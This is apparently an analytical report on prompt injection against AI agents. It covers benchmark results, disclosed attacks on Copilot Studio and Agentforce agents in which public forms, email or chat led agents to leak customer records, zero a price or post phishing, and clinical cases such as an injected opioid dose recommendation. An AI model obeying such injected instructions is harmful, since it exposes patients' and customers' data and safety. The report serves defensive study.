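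### Is the problem close to solved?

Some people think prompt injection is nearly solved, at least for the best models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases this view on the 129 browser scenarios. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said he found this more exciting than any of its other scores.

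The pace of improvement supports them. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate without safeguards fell more than eightfold in the browser test and more than twelvefold in the other two. If the benchmark rate fell another tenfold, to 0.02%, an attacker would need about 3,500 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding once. Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests let the attacker practise on the scenarios used for scoring, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each attempt. With a second layer of checks and an alert member of staff, that level of resistance might be enough for many uses.

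One argument against relying on these results is that the attacks were not developed against Opus 5. The Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed list, and Anthropic warns that such lists can give "a false sense of security", citing the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Shade, which Anthropic used in the coding test, had been refined against earlier models, yet it still succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic had also paid outsiders to attack earlier models directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

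The progress is real, because it appears in adaptive tests as well as fixed ones. But the results don't justify calling the problem solved for a system that can release patient records. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, which is a high proportion, and still succeeded in four with the safeguards in place.

Dziemian and colleagues also limited the competition to harmful actions that were related to the agent's task but that the user would clearly not want, such as hiding an urgent email. They left less clear-cut actions, which would be the hardest for the clinic's agent, to future work. A model could score 0% on these scenarios and still move an appointment for someone with no right to ask.

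Not every organisation uses the best model. Companies often choose cheaper models for high-volume work such as sorting enquiries, and an agent built last year may still run on last year's model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 30.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 20.0% against Sol. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best score in the competition, did much worse on an older and harder Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that it failed 4.7% of the time for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

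A cheaper model can resist injected instructions better than a more expensive one. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in both the coding and the browser tests without safeguards. In October, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. But an organisation benefits only when it moves its agent to the new model, and a clinic that buys its booking software from a supplier may not know which model the software uses.

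## What has been shown against sales, booking and customer-service systems?

Benchmark figures come from agents that researchers created for testing. Since early 2025, security firms have also attacked agents built on two commercial platforms, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce is best known for its customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of a firm's customers and sales enquiries, and Agentforce adds agents that read and act on those records. The attacks were tests, and none of the researchers reported taking a real customer's data.

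### An inbox that anyone could write to

Microsoft promoted Copilot Studio with a video of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built on it. *AgentFlayer* describes how Zenity Labs, the research arm of a firm that sells security for agents, built a simplified replica and attacked it by email. Any message that reached the monitored inbox started the replica. Its job was to forward each request to the right person with the customer's details filled in, so it could read a file of account managers, look up customers in a Salesforce database and send email.

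Zenity's earlier messages had got the agent to disclose the names of its data sources and tools, and later emails used those names to extract data. One made the agent send the whole file of account managers to an outside address, and another made it send customer records from the CRM, dozens at a time. No employee clicked or read anything.

The replica's file had only about ten rows. Zenity estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows per email. One successful email would therefore be enough to get a single customer's phone number, but copying a list of 50,000 customers would take about 500, which somebody might notice.

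Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity confirmed that its attack messages had stopped working. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a detector, and Zenity expected other wordings to get past it. That is plausible, because adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences, but Zenity gave no example of a wording that worked.

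Zenity also advised builders to list the addresses whose messages are allowed to start an agent. That would work for an internal inbox, but a firm that wants to hear from new customers can't list their addresses in advance.

Zenity showed that an agent built on Microsoft's platform, in a way Microsoft had advertised, would email out customer records at a stranger's request. Microsoft accepted that this was a flaw for it to fix. The finding applies to the platform and not necessarily to McKinsey's own agent, which Zenity did not attack and which may have had checks that the replica lacked.

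### Three disclosures through one web form

Salesforce's customers can use a standard feature called Web-to-Lead to put an enquiry form on their websites. Each submission creates a "lead", the CRM's record of a possible customer. In all three of the following cases, a sender injected an instruction into a lead without logging in to anything, and the instruction stayed there until the agent processed it, typically because an employee had asked about that lead.

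Noma Security, another firm that sells protection for AI systems, reported the first case to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) described it as a risk to any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. The agent could read CRM data and be made to send it to an outside web address. Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that an attacker could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) reported that the fix was in place by 8 September.

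A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for the company's users, that the patches stop agents' output "from being sent to untrusted URLs". The data could no longer leave by that route, but the stranger's text still reached the model, which could still follow instructions in it.

Capsule Security published the second case, PipeLeak, on 15 April 2026. The attack again came in through a public lead form, but the agent sent the data out by email, with a tool it was authorised to use, so the list of trusted web addresses did not apply. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) explains that one submission made the agent collect many lead records, not just the one that carried the attack. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, said that the testers never reached a limit on how much the agent would send. The employee who had asked about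 the lead saw no sign that the agent had sent any data.

Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could require human approval before the agent acted. Capsule replied that the defaults were insecure and that constant approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had turned on approval by default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, a small news site that attributes the statement to VentureBeat.

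As Salesforce said, whether PipeLeak worked depended on a setting. The company's decision to change the default suggests that customers were exposed unless an administrator had changed that setting.

Zenity published the third case, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. It used the same web form and bypassed the trusted-address control that Salesforce had enforced after ForcedLeak. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the test extracted company names and deal sizes without anyone clicking a link. Zenity noted that the attack could have targeted any data the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts.

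Here the agent had more access than the task needed. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese account of the research, notes that the agent could read existing customers' accounts as well as leads. Reviewing a new enquiry rarely requires seeing other customers' deals. With access to leads alone, the same attack would still have worked but would have exposed much less.

### Did Microsoft's ShareLeak patch fail?

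Capsule published a Microsoft case, ShareLeak, on the same day as PipeLeak. The attack entered through a comment field on a public form built with SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists. In Capsule's test, Copilot Studio added the comment to the agent's instructions without sanitizing it. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected SharePoint lists and emailed them to an outside address through Outlook.

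Microsoft's data loss prevention software did not intervene, because the message went out through an Outlook action that the system treated as authorised. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, since the system checked whether the agent had permission to send email, and it did.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. These dates come from VentureBeat's article *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), reposted on the site diyhaven858. Read alone, the headline implies that the patch failed. Claw Times interpreted it that way, writing that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), similarly describes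 data leaking "despite patches and safety mechanisms".

The article supports a narrower claim than its headline. During Capsule's testing, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. CSO Online, which saw Capsule's findings before publication, gives the same account and adds that Microsoft patched the issue after the disclosure. Neither article reports any tests after the patch.

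Microsoft's record of the flaw in MITRE's public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists an official fix and doesn't mention any leakage afterwards. On 24 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists exploitation as "none". This evidence suggests that the data left before the patch and that the patch stopped the attack Capsule had reported. None of these accounts includes a test of whether a different message would still work.

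In Capsule's test, the detector flagged the attack, which is usually the hard part, but the email still went out. This is the more useful finding for anyone running an agent, because a detector protects records only if the software blocks the action in response to a warning.

The severity scores for ShareLeak and ForcedLeak don't show that Salesforce's customers were in more danger than Microsoft's, because the scores depend partly on who assigned them and what they counted. Microsoft scored ShareLeak 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard formula for rating flaws, while ForcedLeak's 9.4 came from Noma, the firm that found it, according to Dataconomy (2025). Microsoft entered a high loss of confidentiality for ShareLeak and no loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could read data but not alter it. If the flaw had also allowed serious alterations, the formula would have given 9.1.

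Microsoft also rated ShareLeak "critical", its top category, according to STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The same page gives a statistical estimate of about a 1.4% chance that the flaw will be exploited within 30 days. That is higher than the estimate for about 70% of catalogued flaws, most of which are never exploited.

### Changing a record instead of reading it

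An agent that can edit bookings can cause harm without sending any data out. The security company Tenable built a travel agent in Copilot Studio to demonstrate this (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). Customers could use the agent to make, look up or change bookings. Tenable gave it restrictive instructions and filled its database with invented names and card numbers.

The testers talked to the agent as customers, so any injection was direct, unlike in the email and web-form cases. They got two results, which had different causes.

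In the first test, the agent disclosed other customers' card details. Tenable had given it a tool that fetches one booking at a time, expecting that to limit what any customer could see. When the testers asked for several bookings by number, the agent used the tool several times. Tenable stresses that this required no trickery. The lookup required only a booking number, and nothing checked whether the booking belonged to the person asking.

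A model that resisted every injected instruction could still make the same mistake, so the booking system has to identify the customer and return only that customer's records, whatever the agent requests.

In the second test, an injected instruction made the agent cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates or add guests, and the same permission covered the price. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to particular fields, which would have prevented the price change even if the attacker fully controlled the model.

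The free trip was only a number in a test list, and no money was involved. A real travel company might charge the card through a separate system or notice an invoice for zero. Tenable also didn't test whether an email could produce the same change. But an agent that handled booking requests from an inbox would need similar permission to edit bookings, so the price would also be exposed unless the builder had protected it.

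Tenable's account mentions no response from Microsoft. There may have been little for Microsoft to patch, because Tenable chose the tools and permissions itself. The demonstration is therefore weaker evidence about Copilot Studio but more relevant to organisations that build agents on it. Copilot Studio needs no programming, so an office manager who has never had to think about permissions on individual fields might be the one deciding whether an agent can edit prices.

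On 25 August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that a person would have to confirm eight kinds of agent action, including cancelling an order, finalising a reservation and resetting a password. It gave prompt injection as the reason.

The list did not include sending email. The following April, PipeLeak showed that data could be leaked by email, and Salesforce then extended approval to email actions. In Zenity's SalesBleed test, the agent posted phishing messages to a company's internal channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. The messages appeared under the agent's name, so employees might have trusted them more than an email from outside. According to 三村, some posting actions ran without user confirmation and did not show who had started them. Salesforce added both safeguards, and the last of the fixes was confirmed on 21 September 2026.

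Each of these steps was sensible, but Salesforce extended the approval requirement to one group of actions at a time, and researchers kept finding actions it did not cover. An organisation that builds its own agent could instead require approval for every action that changes or sends something, then exempt those it has judged safe.

Alteration can be easier to undo than disclosure. A firm can reinstate a cancelled order or correct a wrong price if someone notices and the old value is in a log, but it can't recall customer records once they have been emailed to a stranger. Defenders can try to block a leak at the point where data leaves the system, whereas a false price stays inside, in a field that the agent has permission to edit.

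### What a patch fixes

The vendors' fixes work at different points. Microsoft's fix for the Zenity case, if Zenity was right about it, screens incoming messages. This kind of filter protects every tool at once, but only from messages it recognises. The trusted-address list restricts outgoing data. Rewording the attack alone won't defeat it, because it doesn't depend on the message's wording. But it covers only one outgoing channel, so PipeLeak got past it by using email.

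SalesBleed is a different kind of failure, caused by a flaw in the control on web addresses. That control is ordinary software, so an engineer can fix the flaw for every possible message.

None of these patches removed the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, and none was meant to. A patch for one route makes that route safer for everyone on the platform, often without any work by customers. It does not protect an agent that can send data out another way, or correct permissions that a customer set too broadly. After installing the fix for ForcedLeak, a firm still had an agent that read public enquiries and could search the CRM and send email.

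On 3 December 2026, a year after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways an email could make the same office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak data. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products.

Vendors also take weeks or months to fix these flaws. Salesforce had patched ForcedLeak within 42 days of the report. Microsoft took 52 days from the discovery of ShareLeak and 62 from the report of Zenity's attack. Zenity reported SalesBleed on 1 June 2026, and Salesforce fixed the flaw in its address control after 78 days and completed all the fixes after 112. During those periods, the researchers and the vendor knew about the flaw but customers generally did not, so a customer's only protection was whatever limits it had already put on its agent.

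Customers may not hear about a flaw afterwards either. ShareLeak has an entry in the CVE catalogue, which security teams use to track flaws in the software they run. Capsule called Microsoft's decision to create one for an agent platform "highly unusual". Salesforce had issued neither a CVE entry nor a public advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published, and SalesBleed has no CVE entry. A firm that relied on the catalogue would therefore have learned about only one of the three flaws published in 2026. Both vendors host these services and can repair them centrally, so the firm might have had nothing to install, but it would still have had a reason to check its logs for signs that records had already leaked.

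### How far to trust the demonstrations

The firms behind these cases sell products that defend against such attacks, so they benefit from the publicity. Capsule timed its disclosures to coincide with its public launch and the announcement of $7 million in funding. Tenable ends its post by recommending its own product. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), by independent specialists in Microsoft's software, describes an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are "overhyped", but it calls Zenity's findings "sobering reading".

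The vendors' responses leave little doubt that the attacks worked on the systems the researchers tested, since Microsoft and Salesforce had no interest in exaggerating flaws in their own products. Microsoft confirmed Zenity's finding, rated it critical and paid for it, and it published a record of ShareLeak. Salesforce patched ForcedLeak and SalesBleed and changed a default after PipeLeak.

How often these attacks would work is much less clear. Zenity and Tenable reported successes but not how many attempts failed, and neither named the model its agent used. In the Gray Swan competition, about 5% of attempts against tool-calling agents succeeded, and the best models have improved since. A message that hijacked an agent in early 2025 might fail today because the platform now runs a better model. SalesBleed and ReLeak give reason not to assume this, because researchers disclosed them in the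 second half of 2026 and they affected products whose makers had already dealt with earlier attacks.

The demonstrations also don't show that criminals have used these routes. CISA knew of no exploitation of ShareLeak in January 2026, and 三村 found no confirmed abuse of SalesBleed in the published material. The OECD entry classifies ShareLeak and PipeLeak as realised harm, but it is based on Capsule's tests.

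### What the cases have in common

| Case | Way in | What the agent could use | Result in the test | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica (2025) | Email to a monitored inbox | Staff file, CRM records, outgoing email | Records emailed to the sender | Microsoft issued a fix, apparently a message filter |
| ForcedLeak (September 2025) | Public enquiry form | CRM data, links to web addresses | Data sent to an outside address | Salesforce enforced a list of trusted addresses |
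| Tenable's travel agent (December 2025) | Customer chat | Bookings, invented card details, prices | Other customers' cards shown, price set to $0 | None reported |
| ShareLeak (April 2026) | Public SharePoint form | Customer lists, Outlook | Customer data emailed out | Microsoft issued a patch and a CVE entry |
| PipeLeak (April 2026) | Public enquiry form | CRM leads, outgoing email | Lead records emailed out in bulk | Salesforce made approval the default for email actions |
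| SalesBleed (September 2026) | Public enquiry form | CRM leads and accounts, Slack | Account data sent out, phishing posted in Slack | Salesforce repaired the address control and added confirmation in Slack |

Paz identifies three conditions that make an agent exploitable: it can reach private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. Zenity's list after SalesBleed is nearly the same, with the display of links and images as the means of communication. Five of the six cases meet all three conditions, and in each of those five, removing any one condition would have stopped the leak, whatever the model did with the stranger's message. But a customer-service agent needs to look up customers, read enquiries and send replies to be useful, so builders usually have to limit each of these abilities instead of removing it.

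Tenable's zero-price trip doesn't meet all three of Paz's conditions, because the attacker needed no private data and sent nothing out. Untrusted text and permission to change a record were enough. An organisation that checks its agents only against those conditions could therefore approve an agent that sends no messages but can cancel orders, move appointments or alter a person's record.

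## What can go wrong in a clinical system?

A travel company can correct a false price, but a doctor may prescribe from an altered chart before anyone notices the change. Clinics also receive outside text through more channels than an enquiry form, and much of it comes from sources that staff are used to trusting.

### Where outside text enters

Patients send portal messages, fill in intake forms and upload photographs and documents. Other organisations send referral letters, test results and scans. All of this can end up in the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds patients' charts and orders. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that a model connected to the EHR could process instructions planted in an imported note. Images can also carry planted instructions. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025)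 point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals routinely receive scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on an unprotected disc.

A portal message normally comes from a logged-in patient, so the clinic knows whose account sent it. Several people, including the patient, may handle a referral letter before it arrives, and the clinic can seldom check whether anyone changed it. The letter also stays in the chart, where a model may read it years later for a clinician who has never heard of the sender.

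### What is in use and what is still on trial

Epic, a large American supplier of EHRs, has added AI models to several of these routes. More than 85% of its customers use its AI, according to Epic's *Real Results Right Now*. Its charting tool listens to a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders. TechTarget reported that the tool launched in February 2026 in several outpatient specialties. Epic's assistant for patients, Emmie, talks with them in the MyChart portal and by text message, and Epic says it helps them schedule appointments. A newer version also answers health questions, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, was the first to switch it on, according to HIT Consultant's *Epic Unveils ‘Agent Factory’ and Custom Foundation Models at HIMSS 2026* (2026).

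Some agents already take administrative actions. In November 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, put phone agents on general sale that manage appointments, handle prescription renewals and reset portal passwords, according to *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026). Callers verify their identity against the EHR once and can then make several requests. Each health system chooses whether the agent books visits directly or passes the patient's preferences to staff, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health*. The password reset may need the most protection, because a reset for the wrong person could give them access to a patient's whole portal account.

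Portal messages are usually handled more cautiously. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026), from Johns Hopkins University, describes human review of drafted replies as standard practice. The team also had a model flag urgent messages, but only in a sandbox, a test system cut off from live records. They ran it on 6,941 real messages to see whether the software worked and did not measure how often the flags were right. They warn that most AI tools for portal messages reach clinicians long before anyone has studied them with realistic data.

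Other uses are new or still planned. In October, Epic gave its agents a way to perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It plans connections to and from outside agents for 2027 (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*) and is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Heidi, which makes a scribe, a program that writes up consultations, has moved from writing notes to carrying out tasks (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*). Most clinical tools in use today prepare something for a person to approve, but in the newer ones the same incoming text can influence more actions.

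### The harms, and who would notice

The table sets out what an injected instruction could do in a clinic whose agent had the necessary tools.

| Harm | Who might notice | Can the clinic undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Records sent to a stranger | Staff who check tool logs or outgoing mail | No |
| Altered chart | A clinician or patient who knows the old entry | Usually, unless someone has already acted on it |
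| Urgent message sorted as routine | The patient, when nobody replies | Staff can re-sort it but can't recover the lost time |
| Wrong advice sent to a patient | Possibly nobody, if it sounds plausible | Only if the correction arrives before the patient acts |
| Unauthorised order | The clinician who signs it, or the pharmacist | Yes, until the patient takes the drug |
| False statement in a note | A reader who checks it against the original source | Only by finding every later note that repeats it |

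An injected message can lead to disclosed records, an altered chart or a new order only if the agent makes a tool call that the clinic would not have wanted. These risks grow with the agent's permissions. Goh and colleagues recommend, for example, that a discharge assistant prepare medication changes but leave a clinician to approve them.

Injected text can cause wrong triage, wrong advice and false notes without any improper tool call. The agent does the task the clinic assigned, such as sorting or summarising a message, but the injected text changes its conclusion. This is called content manipulation. Limits on tools would not prevent it, and the log would show an ordinary summary saved in the usual place.

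Some of these attacks have ordinary motives. A patient who wants an earlier appointment could try to make a routine message look urgent, which would delay other patients' messages if it worked. A patient who wants a particular drug could try to influence the note the doctor reads. Hurting another patient is harder, because the attacker usually has to get text into that person's chart.

False notes can also outlast the message that caused them. Clinicians can't retake every history, so they rely on earlier notes and copy from them. A model that summarises the chart will also repeat the false statement without showing the original message. An error repeated across three notes then appears to have three separate sources.

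### When records get out

The most serious account of a clinical leak is HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), which describes an unnamed AI scribe that documented visits for more than two million patients a week in several countries. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, found in late 2025 that an attacker could plant instructions in a medical record that a clinician would later import. The scribe's model would follow the instructions and produce text that exploited a flaw in the software that turned notes into PDF files.

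That software had access to far more than it needed. According to HiddenLayer, the flaw exposed passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, access to connected EHRs, and transcripts of two weeks of doctor-patient conversations. The model's only job was to write text, and the leak happened because ordinary software trusted that text. A model with no tools of its own can therefore still cause harm.

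This evidence is weaker than in the Microsoft and Salesforce cases, where the vendors confirmed the flaws. HiddenLayer does not name the scribe's maker or include a response from it, so outsiders cannot check the account. HiddenLayer also does not report that anyone stole patients' data.

In the United States, a leak like this would fall under the Breach Notification Rule of HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. The rule treats an unauthorised disclosure of unencrypted patient information as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, the organisation has to consider what the information was, who received it, whether they actually saw it, and how far the risk has been reduced. If the clinic's agent emailed a patient's record to a stranger, the clinic would struggle on all four points.

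The clinic would then have to notify the patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The 60 days start when the clinic knew about the breach or should have known with reasonable diligence, so they can start before anyone reads the agent's logs. If the breach affected 500 or more people, the clinic would also have to tell the Department of Health and Human Services within the same period, and if more than 500 lived in one state, it would have to tell the local media too. The clinic reports breaches affecting fewer than 500 people to the department annually. An AI supplier that handles records for the clinic has to report its own breaches to the clinic.

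European law sets a shorter deadline for reporting breaches and covers more kinds of breach. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data, so a false allergy entry could count even if nobody outside the clinic saw the chart. HIPAA's notification rule covers improper access, use and disclosure, so it fits such a case less clearly, although HIPAA separately requires organisations to protect records from improper alteration.

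HiddenLayer notes that the scribe's maker said it met HIPAA, the GDPR and several security standards, and that none of them specifically requires protection against prompt injection. That is a good reason not to accept a compliance page as proof of safety. But HIPAA does require organisations to assess the risks to the records they hold, and after the disclosures of the past two years it would be hard to argue that those risks exclude prompt injection.

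### Can injected text change medical advice?

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) reports on scripted conversations between a patient and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The study ran each of 12 medical scenarios three times per model with an injection and three times without. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%) with an injection and in 4 of 108 without one.

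The GPT and Gemini models failed every time, and the Claude model failed in 30 of 36 conversations. After the scripted patient asked about safety, 75 of the 108 conversations still contained the manipulated recommendation at the last turn.

The researchers also tried one scenario on three flagship models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The injection was meant to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. It worked in 14 of 15 runs, and no run without an injection produced the recommendation. These results show that the models could fail badly, but 15 runs of one scenario don't give a general failure rate.

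The recommendations counted as "unsafe" in this study also vary widely in severity. In 45 of the 102 successful attacks, the model recommended red ginseng. That could have serious consequences for someone with cancer or internal bleeding, but in the diabetes and high blood pressure scenarios the researchers rated the harm as moderate, because the danger was a delay in proper treatment.

The paper also contains a counting error. It reports unsafe advice in 33 of 36 conversations at the "extremely high" harm level and 42 of 45 at the "high" level, but it lists five extremely high scenarios and four high ones, which would give 45 and 36 conversations. The two labels were probably swapped. If so, the rates are 93.3% for extremely high harm and 91.7% for high harm, and the total of 102 stays the same.

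The more important limitation for the clinic is how the injection reached the model. The researchers added it to the patient's own question, and in the flagship test they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that changed the question before the model received it. Nothing indicated to the model that the text came from anyone but its user, whereas an inbound message often carries a tag marking it as outside content. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an injection in an inbound message would succeed. It is most relevant to a clinic whose software pastes each enquiry into a user message, because the model would then receive the text in much the same way.

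The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*; Lee, Jang and Choi, February 2026) tests both routes. It contains 9,697 cases, of which 1,226 are attacks. In 644 of the attacks the injection is in the user's question, and in the other 582 it is in a document given to the model as reference material, such as a false update to a treatment guideline. Most of the remaining cases are harmless or ambiguous questions, which show whether a defence makes a model refuse too much.

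The benchmark's main contribution is to measure clinical harm separately from attack success. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 4 for the harm it could do. A rating of 2 or more counts as a successful attack, and 3 or more counts as serious clinical harm. The table shows results without any defence for four of the 13 models tested.

| Model | Injection in question: serious harm | Injection in document: attack success | Injection in document: serious harm |
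|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Attacks through a document succeeded equally often against Qwen and Llama, but they produced serious harm more than 20 times as often with Llama. A hospital that compared the two models only by how often attacks succeeded would have thought them equally safe.

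Attacks through documents caused serious harm more often with medical models than with general ones, averaging about 43% of the time across the six medical models and 15% across the seven general ones. The medical group includes some older and smaller models, so medical training may not be the cause of the difference, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a model built for medicine is harder to mislead.

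None of the four defences worked well everywhere. The lowest rate of serious harm for any model against injections in the question was still 50.7%. For Meditron-70B, a combined defence reduced serious harm from injections in documents to 37.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless questions the model refused from 16.0% to 33.6%.

These rates are rough. Each model faced only 131 attacks per defence, and the rating model's output was unusable 27.2% of the time. The researchers counted answers without a usable rating as unsafe, which probably inflates the rates, most of all for injections in the question. The two kinds of attack also use different medical questions, so the route alone does not explain the gap between them. Every document attack starts with the false document already supplied to the model, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it there. All 13 models are open and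 several generations behind the best commercial ones.

Clusmann and colleagues did the earliest work on prompt injection in medical images, using models from 2024. They gave four models pictures of confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and images of tissue samples. They tested 594 attacks in which added text instructed the model to overlook the disease. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one. The miss rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the four, rose from 17% to 57%.

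They also had a second model check the first one's answer, but this did not significantly help any of the other three models. Even without an attack, these models made too many mistakes for a hospital to rely on them for diagnosis, and all of them have since been replaced. The study is still useful because it established that a scan, like a letter, can carry an instruction.

### Doctronic and the note to the doctor

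Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. In January 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI system, made by Doctronic, renew routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. That month Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot.

In Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, published on 3 March, a tester posing as a patient with back pain gave Doctronic's chatbot false guidance about doses and asked to see a doctor. The chatbot writes a clinical note for the doctor before such a consultation. In this case, the note recommended starting the patient on OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, at three times the usual dose.

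A doctor would probably be suspicious of a patient who asked for a triple dose, but the note presented the dose as the system's own recommendation. Doctronic also saved the note and added it as medical history to the system prompt in the same user's later chats. This moved a patient's words from a user message to the most trusted part of the context, and Mindgard found that the false dose carried over without a new attack.

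Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions before they are authorised and that all of the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), he said that the Utah system is built differently from the chatbot that Mindgard tested. He said it takes medications from the patient's records, can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed and that are on a list of 190, and can't change a dose. A researcher might persuade the chatbot to say that it would change a dose, he said, but "that text doesn't authorize a prescription". Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a different version existed.

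If Pavelle's description is accurate, it is a good answer to concerns about the Utah refills, because the limits he lists are in ordinary software and hold regardless of what the model writes. Utah's AI office also said that Mindgard's findings did not reflect the system used in the pilot.

Pavelle's answer is weaker when applied to the note. He described the problem as unsafe text within a single session, but Mindgard reported that the false dose reappeared in later sessions. He also relied on review by a physician, but the note is part of what the physician reviews. Mindgard didn't test whether the note would deceive a doctor. It used its own accounts, requested no prescriptions and involved no real patients, and it acknowledged that US doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. It demonstrated the method for only one drug, though it said the method would work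 for any.

The tester typed the false guidance into the chat, so this was direct injection, and a real patient who did the same would mainly endanger themselves. The test matters to clinics because of the note. Any system that summarizes a patient's message for a clinician gives the sender a chance to put words into a document that looks like the clinic's own work. Mindgard has also attacked Heidi's scribe, which emergency departments across New Zealand use. According to Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, manipulated prompts made the scribe bypass its safeguards and produce something like a clinical decision.

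Utah's medical licensing board later asked the state to stop the refill programme. Its letter cited side effects and drug interactions, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), so it was not mainly a reaction to Mindgard. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes Pavelle's response that the programme had "defined safeguards" and continuing physician involvement. In July, doctors were still reviewing every refill order, but Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

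### Has a patient been injured?

There is no published case of a patient being injured by prompt injection. The *JAMA Network Open* study used scripted patients, the two benchmarks of documents and images used existing questions and pictures, and neither Mindgard nor HiddenLayer reported harm to a patient.

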